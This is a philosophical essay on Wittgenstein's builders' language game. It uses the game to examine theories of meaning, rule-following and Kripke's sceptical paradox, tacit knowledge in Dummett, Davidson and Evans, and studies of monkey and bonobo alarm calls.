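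The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had an account of such statements that would explain how A can do this even though he could never describe what "slab" does. As Gauker explains in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching* (2025), Sellars thought that in "'Gog' means slab" the last word serves as a label for the role that "slab" plays in the speaker's own language, instead of being used in its ordinary way. The sentence assigns "gog" to the same role. A doesn't have to describe that role, as long as he and B can play the game in which "slab" has it.

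A can pair one word with another, but he still cannot tell a visitor who has never seen the game that B is to bring a slab when A calls "Slab!", because he has no words for calling or bringing. To have the third ability as the theorist has it, he would need a vocabulary for what the builders *do*, and the word "means" does not give him one.

### What an explanation adds

The builders could build the wall without any of these additions, and Christopher Gauker thinks ordinary conversation doesn't depend on them either. Donald Davidson held that people who understand one another can be described as using a theory of what the other's words mean. When critics replied that nobody is constantly applying such a theory, he answered that the process need not be conscious. Gauker denies that it has to happen even unconsciously. If a tourist asks him the way to a church, he replies without deliberating,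 "Go to the end of this street. Turn left", and neither of them thinks about what the words mean.

Gauker calls this basic linguistic communication, in which one person informs another about their surroundings in a way that helps them to achieve what they want. His examples are questions and statements, but the point applies at least as well to orders for stones. He also hypothesizes that such exchanges work because hearing words restricts the course of the hearer's mental images. B's images might help him fetch the slab without resembling anything in A's mind. One can accept Gauker's claim about meaning without accepting this hypothesis, since the claim requires only that B can respond to the call without first working out what it means.

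Jasper van den Herik (2019), in *Talking about Talking*, takes the opposite view, though he works in the tradition that Harris founded. He argues that talk about language is part of what makes something a language, rather than an optional extra that people could add to a language they already had.

Some people suppose that somebody once understood an utterance before anyone could recognise one utterance as a repetition of another. Van den Herik asks what this first understanding could have been. If it meant that the speaker and hearer had similar associations, nobody could say how similar the associations had to be. In ordinary life, we judge that someone has understood a request to open the window if he opens it. Van den Herik concludes that understanding is a gradual grasp of how people use things, including words, so hearers must experience words as things that they and others can repeat.

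This much seems true of B, who has to hear Tuesday's "Slab!" as the same call as Monday's. But recognising a call is not the same as talking about it. To connect the two, van den Herik relies on the further claim that skill with words is open to correction, and that practices of talking about words provide the criteria for it. The tribe of §6 may still satisfy him better than Harris's pair does, because its children practise repeating words after their teacher. They therefore have a practice concerned with words as such, although they have no word for "word". He also does not deny that creatures without such practices could communicate. He thinks that a small child's first utterances work by directing somebody's attention, and A's calls could certainly do that.

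Gauker holds that talk of meaning serves to regulate the use of language, even if builders can manage without it. Suppose someone says that a man was only "dissembling" when he denied being in love, and the hearer doesn't know the word. Explaining it lets the conversation continue. Gauker regards such explanations as proposals to use a word in a certain way. The person who explains can cite past use in support but isn't strictly bound by it, and a hearer who accepts the proposal commits to keeping to it.

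This conflicts with the natural idea that when A finally says what "slab" means, he puts into words something he knew all along. Gauker's account fits "arch" well, because nobody on the site had a use for the word until A introduced it, so A was not reporting anything. It fits "slab" less well. Suppose B tricks a new apprentice by pointing to a beam and saying that this is what "slab" means. The apprentice accepts this, brings beams all morning, and cannot understand why A is angry. B said something false about how A uses the word, as years of deliveries prove, and did not merely make an unpopular proposal.

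Hertzberg's remarks about dictionaries suggest where each view is right. *In the Midst of Language* argues that a definition gets its authority from being true to what speakers do, and not the other way round. That is why B's trick counts as a lie. But a definition cannot decide every new case. A teacher sends a student, Stella, to find an empty lecture room, and she reports that one is empty although some students are still there, talking. She thought they didn't matter, but he thinks they do. The dictionary definition of "empty" as "containing nothing" doesn't help, because the room is full of furniture and neither of them minds that. They have to settle the matter by considering what he wants the room for.

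So an explanation must fit past use where that use is clear, and is a proposal where it isn't. Suppose the theorist returns to builders who have all three additions and reads them the notebook. They can immediately agree that "slab" means slab, because that fits everything they have done. If the theorist then shows them the gauge and says that only a stone that fits through the slot is a slab, they may agree to that too. From then on, A can hold a stone too thick for the slot against the gauge and say "No", and he will be right, although he would have accepted the same stone the week before.

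## Fitting a rule and following a rule

When A holds a thick stone against the gauge and says "No", he is clearly applying a rule. It is less clear whether he was applying one in the years before the theorist made the gauge, when he was already sending back wrong stones. Everything the builders did in those years fitted the entry "'slab' means slab". But a dropped slab also fits the law of falling bodies, and nobody thinks it could break that law by mistake. To follow a rule, the builders would have to act on it and treat it as the standard for which stones are right.

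### Where B's rule might be

In §82 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what we mean by "the rule by which he proceeds" when we talk about someone using words. We might mean a hypothesis that describes his use of words well, a rule he looks up, or the rule he gives us when we ask. B cannot give anyone a rule, because he has no words for stating one, and the building site of §2 contains nothing for him to look up. That leaves the hypothesis, which the theorist formed to describe what B does.

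In §86, Wittgenstein does give B a table to consult. In this version of the game, A shows B written signs, and the table pairs each sign with a picture of a building stone. B finds the sign, looks at the picture next to it and fetches a stone like the one shown. Wittgenstein calls the table a rule that B follows in carrying out orders. If B brings the wrong stone, A can point to the row in the table.

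B still has to learn how to read the table. Somebody could read it diagonally, matching each sign with the picture one row down. A diagram with arrows could show B that he should read straight across, but then he would have to learn how to read arrows. Wittgenstein asks whether the table was incomplete without the arrows. His remarks in §87 suggest that it was not, since an explanation needs a further one only where somebody would otherwise misunderstand it. B can follow the table because his training succeeded, and he was also trained in §2.

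The hypothesis has its own weakness, which Wittgenstein illustrates in §83. Some people are playing with a ball in a field. They start various games without finishing them, throw the ball about aimlessly, and chase one another with it for a joke. An onlooker says they have been following definite rules at every throw. With enough patience he could write down rules that fit every throw, but the game they described would be his own invention. The builders' behaviour is far more regular, so the theorist's entries are not contrived in the same way, but the theorist still needs some reason to think that the rules matter to the builders.

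### How to recognise a mistake

Wittgenstein suggests where to find such a reason in §54 of the *Investigations*. He describes a game that people learn only by watching others play. Its rules aren't written down, but an observer can read them off from the play as if they were laws of nature. But laws of nature do not allow for mistakes. If a planet leaves its predicted path, the mistake is the astronomer's. When B brings a beam at the call "Slab!", the theorist has to decide whether B has made a mistake or the notebook is wrong.

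According to Wittgenstein, the players' own behaviour helps the observer decide whether one of them has made a mistake. People who correct a slip of the tongue behave in a characteristic way, which we could recognise even without knowing their language. Suppose A calls "Slab!" and B lifts a beam, then puts it down and takes a slab instead. Or suppose B delivers the beam, A shakes his head and calls "Slab!" again, and B hurries back to the stack. In either case, the theorist can keep the entry for "slab" and record a mistake. If A sets the beam in the wall without a pause, and the same thing happens all week, the theorist needs to revise the entry.

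This method works only if the theorist can recognise a shake of the head as a correction. In §206 Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in a country with an unknown language, and asks when we would say that the people there gave orders, obeyed them or rebelled against them. He answers that we interpret an unknown language by reference to the behaviour human beings share. If the builders smiled when they were brought the wrong stone and wept when they were brought the right one, the theorist might get every entry backwards.

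In §207 the explorer meets people who seem to speak while they go about ordinary human activities. Their actions look sensible, but nobody can find a regular connection between the sounds and the actions. Yet if one of these people is gagged, their actions fall into confusion, as ours would. Wittgenstein says there is not enough regularity for us to call this language. Gagging A would stop the work too, but A's calls are regularly connected with what B does.

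Regularity alone doesn't make a game, however. In §200 two people yell and stamp their feet in a way that can be translated into the moves of a chess game. Wittgenstein asks what right we would have to say that they were playing. The translation fits perfectly, so something other than fit must be missing. It would help to know how they responded to a stamp that translated into an illegal move. If neither person ever objected or took it back, they would not be playing chess, even though their actions could be translated into it.

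### Two grammars in Denmark

Signs of correction can show that the builders are following some rule without showing which one. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the American philosopher W. V. Quine explains this difficulty with a story about Danish schoolboys.

1. Two systems of English grammar, one old-fashioned and one modern, produce exactly the same infinite set of sentences.
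2. The boys in one school learn English by the old system, and the boys in another learn it by the modern one.
3. In the end all the boys sound alike, so both systems fit what every boy says.
4. Each system guides only the boys who learned it, and neither guides native English speakers, though both fit what native speakers say.

Quine says that behavior fits a rule if the rule truly describes it, and that a rule guides behavior only if it helps cause it. He adds that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. By this standard no rule guides B. But no rule guides the man in §31 either, since he learned chess by watching and never formulated a rule, and it seems wrong to say that he merely happens to move his bishops diagonally.

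Quine was criticizing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers have one particular system of rules in mind, though they are not conscious of it. Quine asks what evidence could show that they have this system in mind and not another that produces the same sentences. For example, one grammar might divide a sentence ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is correct wouldn't help, because we don't yet know what our question means. Quine allows that there could be evidence, such as speakers' dispositions to accept some transformations of the sentence and not others. He only insists that linguists say what would count as evidence.

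The three theories that fit the four calls (Rabern's, Parikh's and the plain list) are in the same position as the two grammars. If Quine is right, the theorist loses less from B's silence than one might expect, because an English builder could talk about his words at length and still not know whether "slab" comes with a silent "put".

Chomsky replied that Quine's problem arises in every science, since all theories go beyond their evidence, and physicists do not conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true. To choose between two grammars for the same sentences, a linguist can study how children learn the language, how adults process sentences and what goes on in the brain. Even evidence from Japanese may be relevant to English, if all children start with the same capacity for language. To avoid quarrels over the word "know", Chomsky said that speakers "cognize" their grammar.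 A reviewer of his *Rules and Representations* in The New York Review of Books explained that in this sense an infant who has not begun to speak already cognizes grammar, because it has the right modules in its brain, and observed that even rules and representations become physiology.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Chomsky answered Quine. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that he did, but disagrees with it. King prefers Michael Devitt's approach, which distinguishes the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the rules by which speakers process them. On this approach, a grammar can be correct about the sentences without being in anyone's head. Slezak (2007) replies that Devitt's complaints rest on attributing to Chomsky a conception of mental representation that Chomsky rejects.

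Chomsky's answer seems good on the question of evidence. If B's brain stored four separate pairings, a physiologist might one day find this out, and Gareth Evans later proposed a test of causes that needs no physiologist. But the discovery would not tell us which stones B *ought* to bring. Suppose a quirk in B's brain makes him bring a beam when asked for a slab whenever it rains. The quirk causes his behaviour as much as anything else in his brain does, yet we would call the result a mistake.

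### Rules that the teachers hold

Wilfrid Sellars described a middle case between fitting a rule and being able to state it, in which the standard is outside B's head. "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) begins with a regress. If learning a language is learning to obey its rules, and nobody can obey a rule without understanding it, then the learner already needs a language in which to understand the rules. That language has rules too, which the learner would need a further language to understand, and so on, so B could never have learned his first word.

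Sellars escapes the regress by denying that learners start by obeying rules. A creature's behaviour can occur because it belongs to a pattern, even if the creature has no thought of the pattern. In his example, natural selection favoured bees whose dances directed other bees to nectar, so the pattern helps to explain each dance, although no bee intends the pattern.

Sellars (1974) later explained in *Meaning as Functional Classification* that teachers can select behaviour too, and do so deliberately. They reason that learners ought to behave in a certain way, and that they themselves ought therefore to do whatever will bring this about. The learner conforms to a rule about how things ought to *be* because the teacher obeys a rule about what to *do*. Sellars compares the learner's correct behaviour to sorrow for somebody who has lost a friend, which is right to feel even though sorrow isn't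 something people do to comply with a rule.

This describes B rather well. He brings slabs because his teachers wanted slabs brought, so his fetching does more than fit the rule. If they had wanted the children to hide slabs at the call, he would now be hiding them. The rule therefore helps explain what B does, even if he doesn't grasp it.

Sellars's account is hard to apply to the tribe of §6. His teachers know the rules and think about how the words ought to function. For the purposes of his paper, he treats thinking as speaking, or being ready to speak, though he admits this is a radical simplification. The tribe's adults have only four words, and cannot think in those words that children ought to bring slabs. An English foreman who trained B could know the rule even if B didn't, but in the tribe nobody seems to know it. Sellars also says that learners become full members of the community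 only when they can talk about language, criticise other speakers and train themselves, so the builders would remain learners all their lives.

The philosopher Meredith Williams asks less of the teachers. She thinks the builders' game shows that we can describe competence with words without using propositions or a systematic theory of meaning. B still needs some way to connect a word with stones he has not yet seen. Williams calls this a problem of normative similarity, because a new stone has to be the same as the old ones in the relevant respect. Pointing cannot solve this problem, because a child must already be able to sort things into kinds to pick out the right feature.

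Williams's solution is that the adults' competence supports the child's until the child can manage alone. The adults treat the child's first noises as words, and their judgement determines which stones count as the same. They need no formula for this, because they find it obvious whether a stone is another slab, and they accept or return it accordingly. This suits the tribe better than Sellars's account does, because a teacher who can also push a stone away needs only four words. But it relies on what the adults find obvious, and they too have handled only a limited number of stones.

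### The fifty-seventh course

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke turned that limitation into a paradox in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. For some decades Kripke's interpretation sometimes seemed more important than Wittgenstein's text, according to the introduction to an anniversary issue of *The Journal for the Philosophy of Language, Mind and the Arts* (2024). Chomsky considered Kripke's argument the most interesting general criticism of his own programme.

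Kripke's example is addition. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and define a new operation, which Kripke calls "quus":

- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

A person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. A sceptic says that the person has always meant a different operation, quus, by "plus", so the answer should be 5. All the person's earlier sums agree with both addition and quus.

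The builders can have the same problem. Suppose they have often built walls, but never one with more than 56 courses, or layers of stone. Here are two rules for the call "Slab!":

- The plain rule: bring a slab.
- The bent rule: bring a slab if A is working on one of the first 56 courses, and otherwise bring a beam.

A now starts on the fifty-seventh course and calls "Slab!". B brings a slab, and the sceptic objects that he should have brought a beam. B cannot answer by pointing to his past deliveries, because they all fit both rules. His lessons took place on the ground, and A's nods and scowls concerned lower courses, so they don't help him either. Even if a picture of a slab has always come into B's mind at the call, the bent rule may require him to act on the picture up to the fifty-sixth course and ignore it after that.

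An English builder cannot answer the sceptic by protesting that he meant a slab *however high the wall was*. He has used the words "however high" on only a limited number of occasions too, and the sceptic can invent a bent rule for them. So B is no worse off for being unable to make this protest.

The sceptic expects B to bring a slab, as everybody does, but asks which fact about B makes a slab the *correct* stone. Unlike Quine, the sceptic isn't complaining about a shortage of evidence, since Kripke allows us to know everything about B's past behaviour and everything that has gone through his mind. Saying that the plain rule is simpler doesn't help. Simplicity may help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but we can't use it to work out what the fact is.

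A natural answer is that B was disposed all along to bring a slab at the fifty-seventh course. Just as salt is soluble before anybody puts it in water, B had this disposition before the wall was high enough to reveal it. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite, whereas addition covers numbers too large for anyone to think of. This objection matters less for the builders, because B can easily bring slabs for a fifty-seventh course. B couldn't do so for a wall of a million courses, but the builders may never have meant anything about such a wall.

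Kripke's objection about mistakes is more serious. At dusk B regularly mistakes thick blocks for slabs, so he is disposed to bring either when he hears "slab". If his dispositions determine what the call means, it means "slab" by day and "slab or thick block" at dusk, and he never makes a mistake. The theorist could count only what B does in good conditions, but would then have to define good conditions without saying that they are the ones in which B brings the right stone.

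B's disposition to correct himself is more promising. In the morning he sees last night's block in the wall and pulls it out, and he never pulls out a slab to replace it with a block. The theorist can use this to tell B's mistakes from his correct deliveries, much as §54 suggests. But correcting is one more thing B is disposed to do, and he may do it badly. If exhaustion made him replace slabs with beams at a great height, we would call that a mistake too. B's dispositions can rule out the bent rule as a description of him, but they don't explain what we mean by "wrong".

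Kripke answers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, by asking when other people are entitled to say that B means slab by "slab", rather than looking for a fact about B alone. They are entitled if his deliveries agree with theirs often enough. If B brings a beam to the fifty-seventh course and the other builders would have brought a slab, they can send him back. He then has a standard outside himself, which he lacked when we considered him in isolation.

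The difficulty is that all the builders might change together. Suppose everyone in the tribe brings a beam at the fifty-seventh course and sees nothing odd in it. Nobody would call this a mistake, and the theorist could not tell whether the call had changed its meaning or had always required a beam at that course. In §241 an objector accuses Wittgenstein of letting human agreement decide what is true. He replies that people agree in the language they use, and that this is not an agreement in opinions. In §242 he gives measurement as an example. We would not call something measuring unless its results were fairly constant, but that does not mean that people decide a wall's height by vote. Similarly, the builders could not have a word for slabs unless they usually agreed about which stones were slabs, but they could still all be wrong about one stone in bad light.

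Many readers think that Kripke stopped too early in §201. The section begins with the paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because any action can be made to agree with the rule. But Wittgenstein immediately calls this a misunderstanding, which he says arises because we keep putting one interpretation behind another. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule and going against it. In §199 he calls obeying a rule a custom, and says that there could not have been just one occasion on which somebody obeyed a rule. In §202 he concludes that obeying a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it.

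On this view B doesn't have to choose between the plain rule and the bent one when he hears the call. Wittgenstein points out in §213 that a doubt can be possible in certain circumstances without anyone having it. In §208 he distinguishes teaching that applies only to the examples given from teaching that points beyond them, and B's lessons were always of the second kind. He also says that when he teaches someone by examples and practice, he does not communicate less than he knows himself. If this is right, the theorist has no extra understanding that rules out the bent rule and that B lacks. If asked why a slab is right at the fifty-seventh course, the theorist can say a few sentences more than B, but will then have to say, as Wittgenstein does in §217, "This is simply what I do."

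A determined sceptic will answer that the practice is also finite, and that the builders may have been following a deviant rule from the beginning. He will not let us describe the practice as bringing slabs unless we can derive that description from movements and noises. Wittgenstein does not show how to do this, and he probably did not think it could be done. Anyone who finds this demand reasonable will feel cheated. But the sceptic's doubt applies equally to the theorist and every other English speaker, so it cannot show that B in particular fails to follow a rule.

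### Treating a rule as a rule

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue instead that in these sections Wittgenstein gave up the idea that speaking a language is following rules, and that he was right to do so. He says in §219 that he obeys the rule "blindly". If someone has no reason for applying a rule as they do, Glüer and Wikforss think, nothing separates following it from behaving regularly. If they are right, failing to follow rules of meaning would not set B apart from English speakers, who would not be following such rules either.

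In the anniversary issue, William Child replies that a person can have reasons for what he does even if he eventually runs out of them. Someone continuing the series writes 1002 after 1000 because he is adding 2 each time and the rule requires 1002. If we ask why it requires that, he can say that he is doing the same as before. If we ask why this counts as the same, he can only answer that it just does, but he still had a reason for writing 1002. A parrot that produced the same series would have no reason, because it has no sense that 1004 would be wrong.

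Child does not think the difference can be reduced to anything simpler, but he illustrates it with an example from Wittgenstein. An anthropology book may record how a country treats thieves, and a statute book may say much the same in similar words. A judge who consults the statute before sentencing a thief uses it as a rule, not as a report. People also don't have to be able to state a rule to use it as one. Child once came across the phrase "cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knew at once that it was wrong, but he only later worked out that "cometh" is singular. Similarly, a chess player may be unable to state the rules accurately, or at all, but she must be able to make judgements such as "you can't move the bishop like that".

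B falls somewhere between the chess player and the parrot. He cannot say that a stone is wrong, whereas everyone in Child's examples can say things of that kind. Child also holds that someone can treat a rule as a rule only if they know that it is one. If knowing this requires the concept of a rule, B does not meet the condition. But Child warns against too intellectual a view of such knowledge, and cites Wittgenstein's remark to his students in 1939 that anyone with the right training would "automatically follow certain rules" for a new colour word. B needs some way of treating deliveries as right or wrong, and he might do that with his hands rather than with words.

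The head-shaking that interested the theorist earlier is not quite enough to show that anyone thinks a rule has been broken. A man who wants a slab and gets a beam will be annoyed either way. We have to look at cases in which the stone A needs is not the stone the call requires.

- A needs a beam but calls "Slab!" by a slip of the tongue, and B brings a slab. If A slaps his own forehead and calls "Beam!", he is treating B's delivery as correct, though it is useless to him.
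- A needs a beam and again calls "Slab!" by mistake, but B picks up a beam without noticing. If B then sees what he is carrying and turns back to the stack, he is treating his own delivery as wrong, though it would have been useful.

If A always scowled at useless stones and never at useful ones, wants and habits would explain everything that happened on the site, and the theorist could leave rules out of the explanation. If the builders regularly behaved as in these two cases, it would be perverse to deny that they followed a rule, because they would be judging deliveries by a standard other than what A wanted or what B usually did. Wittgenstein doesn't say which kind of builders he has in mind, but he could make them rule-followers without adding any words to their language.

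### Calls in the forest

Animals make a good test of this, because linguists have written theories of meaning for their calls too. *Monkey semantics* (Schlenker et al., 2014) gives a formal theory of the alarm calls of male Campbell's monkeys, based on observations and field experiments in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast and on Tiwai Island in Sierra Leone. Both places have eagles, but only Taï has leopards. The monkeys have two basic alarm calls, "krak" and "hok", and can add "-oo" to either, which gives them four calls, as many as the builders have. "Hok" is associated with eagles, and "-oo" weakens the alarm. In Taï the monkeys often use "krak" for leopards, but on Tiwai they use it for dangers in general.

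Schlenker and colleagues offer two explanations of the difference. One is that "krak" has a different meaning in each place. The other is that it means a general alarm in both, but competes with the more specific calls. A monkey in Taï that hears "krak" can rule out an eagle, because the caller would then have used "hok", and can rule out a minor disturbance, because the caller would have added "-oo". That leaves a serious danger on the ground, usually a leopard in Taï. On Tiwai the same reasoning would leave almost nothing, so the call keeps its general meaning.

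Both explanations are meant to fit the same calls, so Quine's question about the schoolboys also applies to the monkeys. Schlenker and colleagues do not claim that the second explanation requires monkeys to reason about what callers have in mind, and they allow that the competition between calls could be automatic. They use formal semantics to state exactly what each hypothesis predicts, which does not imply that the monkeys' system shares an origin or any deep properties with human language.

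In 2015 Camille Coye and colleagues played recordings of Campbell's monkeys to wild Diana monkeys, which live alongside them and respond to their alarms. They removed the ending "-oo" from some calls and added it to others. The Diana monkeys reacted more strongly to calls without the ending, including those the researchers had removed it from. This is better evidence for a structured theory than any list of which calls go with which dangers. The experiment shows that the ending affects what hearers do, but not that a monkey would regard any use of it as incorrect.

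In *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos* (2025), Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend looked for structure in the animals' calls. They analysed 700 recordings from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and noted more than 300 features of the circumstances, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. Then they took a method from computational linguistics that represents words as points in a space, with words that occur in similar surroundings close together, and used it to place calls given in similar circumstances close together. They counted a combination of calls as compositional if it had its own meaning and that meaning was related to the meanings of its parts.

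Four combinations passed, and in three of them one call seemed to modify the other instead of just adding to it. The difference is like that between "red slab" and "thick slab" in English. A red slab is red and is a slab, but a thick slab is only thick for a slab, and may be thin compared with a block. Berthet and colleagues conclude that bonobo calls are more like human language in this respect than researchers had supposed.

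The study is limited because Berthet and colleagues inferred meanings from the circumstances in which bonobos call, and did not play the combinations back to see whether other bonobos understood them as the analysis predicts. The four combinations are also few enough to list individually, whereas the builders' extended language produces 150 forms of order even in Rabern's reduced version. Berthet and colleagues attribute meaning and structure to the calls without attributing to the bonobos any view about how the calls ought to be used.

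To find that, we would need to see how animals treat mistakes. The vervet monkeys of East Africa give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Young vervets make many mistakes, such as giving the eagle call for a harmless bird or a falling leaf. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who studied vervets in Kenya, reported that adults often call too when an infant calls at a real eagle, but tend to look up and stay silent when there is no eagle. Infants become more accurate as they grow, and the adults' response may help them. This is close to what Sellars says about bees, since the behaviour acquires a pattern that nobody intends. But Cheney and Seyfarth found little sign that adults set out to correct the young. An adult that looks up and sees a leaf learns that there is no eagle and can go back to feeding without treating the infant's call as wrong.

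## Whether users know the theory without being able to state it

A man who turns back to the stack because he is carrying the wrong stone has a standard for which stone the call requires. He may have it because he knows what the theorist wrote in the notebook, or something equivalent, and uses that knowledge as he works. But he may have only a skill, which the notebook entries describe but play no part in.

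The same question arises on a larger scale for English speakers. Hardly any have heard the sentence "The lintel sneezed", yet they understand it at once. A theory of meaning can derive the sentence's meaning from a clause for "lintel", a clause for "sneezed" and a rule for combining the two. Many philosophers and linguists have therefore supposed that English speakers know and use these clauses without being able to state them.

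Speakers certainly know some things about particular sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* reports Stephen Stich's distinction between knowing that "Mary had a little lamb" is ambiguous and knowing the theory from which such facts follow. Most people will agree that the sentence is ambiguous once they notice that "had" can mean "ate". Few would recognise the theory if they saw it, and the dispute is about whether they know it anyway.

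### Dummett on speaking with a purpose

Michael Dummett argued for many years that speakers do know a theory of meaning for their language, though only implicitly. According to Cheng-hung Tsai's *Can, or Should, Dummett Solve the Delivery Problem?*, his main reason was that people speak on purpose. To do something on purpose, a person has to know what they are doing and roughly what will result. A skill alone need not involve such knowledge, since a swimmer may not know how she stays afloat. Dummett concluded that knowing how to speak Spanish must be more than being able to speak it.

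He also argued that this knowledge cannot in general be of a kind that speakers can state.

1. Suppose that understanding a language consists in knowing a theory of meaning that one can state.
2. A speaker has to state the theory in some language.
3. If it is the same language, the speaker must already understand what the theory was supposed to explain.
4. If it is a different language, understanding that one requires another theory, in yet another language, and so on without end.

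Sellars began from a similar regress about rules and concluded that learners conform to rules they do not grasp. Dummett concluded that speakers do grasp the theory, but not in words. If B grasps a theory at all, it must be in this way, because he has no language in which to state one.

Chomsky placed speakers' knowledge of grammar in an unconscious mechanism, but Dummett refused to do the same with knowledge of meaning. He thought we had no need of a theory that treats people as natural objects making noises and reacting to them. To tell who has the knowledge, he instead required the theorist to say, for each proposition in the theory, how speakers show in practice that they know it. The four entries in the notebook easily meet this requirement, since B shows that he knows the entry for "slab" by bringing slabs. Rabern's clause for the silent "put" does not, because nothing B does shows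 that he knows this clause rather than one that includes the putting in the meaning of "here".

Dummett later doubted whether implicit knowledge explained anything. He wrote that knowledge helps to explain an ability only if it delivers the relevant information when the person needs it. A clerk who has memorized the notebook can recall the entry for "slab" when A calls. Nobody has described how implicit knowledge would give B that information in time to act on it. Dummett still believed that mastering a language was more than a practical ability, but he found the extra element "exceedingly difficult to describe". Tsai thinks Dummett made this problem insoluble for himself by ruling out accounts based on dispositions or unconscious processing, either of which could explain how speakers use what they know.

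The argument from purpose also seems to support less than Dummett wanted. When A calls "Slab!" to get a slab, he has to know that the call will get him one, but he knows this about the order as a whole. A swimmer heading for the far bank knows where her strokes will take her, and we do not conclude that she knows a theory of swimming.

### Davidson's more modest claim

The philosopher John Foster found it unnatural, and perhaps incoherent, to say that people know something to which they have no conscious access. In 1976 he proposed that we look for a theory that would be enough for understanding the language if somebody knew it, rather than ask what speakers implicitly know.

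Donald Davidson gladly accepted this. Dummett noticed that Davidson's early essays credited speakers with implicit knowledge, but his later ones abandoned that claim. In the later view, people "speak and understand in accord with a theory", and we need the theory only to describe what they can do.

Barry Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, describes how Davidson's interpreter would arrive at such a theory. The interpreter first finds out in what circumstances speakers take whole sentences to be true, then looks for parts that make the same contribution to many sentences, and uses them to predict when the speakers will accept new ones. The interpreter would have to begin differently with the builders, who take nothing to be true because they only give and carry out orders. The obvious alternative is to begin with which stones A accepts and which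 he sends back.

Smith worries that a theory reached by this method might make good sense of what people do and still conflict with what they take themselves to be saying. English speakers can protest if an interpreter gets them wrong. But if the theorist wrote that "slab" means flat stone, and every flat stone on the site was a slab, neither builder could object.

Davidson's claim is also easy to satisfy. If someone gives only sixteen different orders, a list of sixteen entries would be enough to understand him, and so would a few clauses from which the sixteen follow. Davidson preferred clauses for single words when he wrote about English because English has infinitely many sentences, so nobody could list them all. On a building site, the list may be short. His approach then lets the theorist use either theory, without attributing one rather than the other to the builders. He would not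 have considered this a defect, since he was not trying to describe anything inside the speakers.

### Evans's hundred sentences

Gareth Evans thought there could be a fact about which theory was right for a given speaker even if several theories fitted everything the speaker said. He argued for this in 1981 using a language with ten names ("a", "b", "c" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G", "H" and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) sets out the two theories that Evans compared.

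- The list theory has 100 clauses, one for each sentence. One of them says that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- The structured theory has 21 clauses. Ten say what the names refer to, for instance that "a" refers to John. Ten say what the predicates are true of, for instance that "F" is true of bald things. The last says that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to.

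Three of the 21 clauses together imply that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, which is also the list's entry for that sentence. The two theories agree on the other 99 sentences too, so a speaker who understands all 100 behaves as both theories predict.

Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of a theory is a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own clause. Someone tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if, on hearing "a" with any predicate they understand, they take the sentence to be true just when John is as the predicate says. A person with 100 separate habits would do the same, so this behaviour alone does not distinguish the theories. Evans therefore meant "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, which requires an underlying state of the speaker that causes the behaviour. The speaker has 100 such states according to the list theory, but only 20 according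 to the structured theory, where each state helps to explain the response to ten different sentences.

Evans thought a good theory of the speaker's brain would settle which was correct, but he also described evidence we could collect without one.

- Learning: ten well-chosen sentences can contain all twenty words. If people who have learned only those ten can understand the other ninety, they have not been learning the sentences one by one.
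- Loss: if an illness takes away "Fa" and the other nine sentences containing "a" along with it, they probably depended on a single state.
- Perception: as Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, report, Evans also thought experiments could show what structure people hear in a sentence.

Wright accepts that such findings would be highly significant, but he thinks Evans was wrong to treat evidence about the brain as decisive, because we would need the facts about how people learn and lose language to decide which theory of the brain to believe.

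### When B forgets "slab"

We can cut the extended language of §8 down to the size of Evans's example. Suppose A always says a letter from "a" to "d" and then one of the four nouns. There are 4 × 4 = 16 orders, from "a, block" for one block to "d, beam" for four beams. The list theory has sixteen clauses, one for each order. The structured theory has eight, which assign the numbers one to four to the letters and a kind of stone to each noun. It also has a rule of combination, that B is to bring A that number of stones of that kind.

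Suppose B falls off the scaffold and forgets the word "slab". On the structured theory, one thing has gone wrong with him, so he can no longer carry out "a, slab", "b, slab", "c, slab" or "d, slab", but he carries out the other twelve orders as well as before. On the list theory, there is no such thing as forgetting "slab", because B has a separate ability for each of the sixteen orders. A fall that made him unable to carry out "c, slab" could easily leave him able to bring two slabs at "b, slab".

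If the sixteen abilities were separate, it would be a surprising coincidence if B lost only the four slab orders. There are 1,820 ways to lose four orders out of sixteen, and the four lost orders share a word in only eight of them, one for each noun and one for each letter. A single case would not prove much, because the damage from a fall is not random. But if several injured assistants each lost all the orders containing one noun or one letter, and no others, the theorist would have good reason to reject the list.

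| What happens to B | If he has sixteen separate abilities | If he has a state for each word |
|---|---|---|
| A teaches him "a, arch" | He can carry out one new order | He can carry out four new orders, up to "d, arch" |
| He can no longer carry out any order with "slab" in it | Four abilities have failed at the same time | One state has failed |
| He can no longer carry out any order with "c" in it | Four abilities have failed at the same time | One state has failed |
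| A starts to use "slab" for a thinner stone | He needs four corrections | He needs one |

The theorist would have to make sure that B had forgotten the word and not the stone. If A silently holds up a slab and points to the stack, and B fetches another slab, then B can still recognise slabs. B's response to "c, slab" may be even more informative. Suppose he hesitates, then brings three pillars. The number is right but the kind of stone is wrong, as one would expect if "c" and "slab" had separate states and B had lost only the second. If he had instead lost a single unstructured ability to respond to "c, slab", he would have no reason to bring three of anything.

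None of this applies to the four-word language of §2. Evans's test depends on words that occur in several orders, but in this language each word is a complete order and occurs in no other. A theory with a clause for each word therefore has the same four clauses as a theory with a clause for each order. If B forgets "slab", he loses only that order, and if he learns "arch", he gains only that one.

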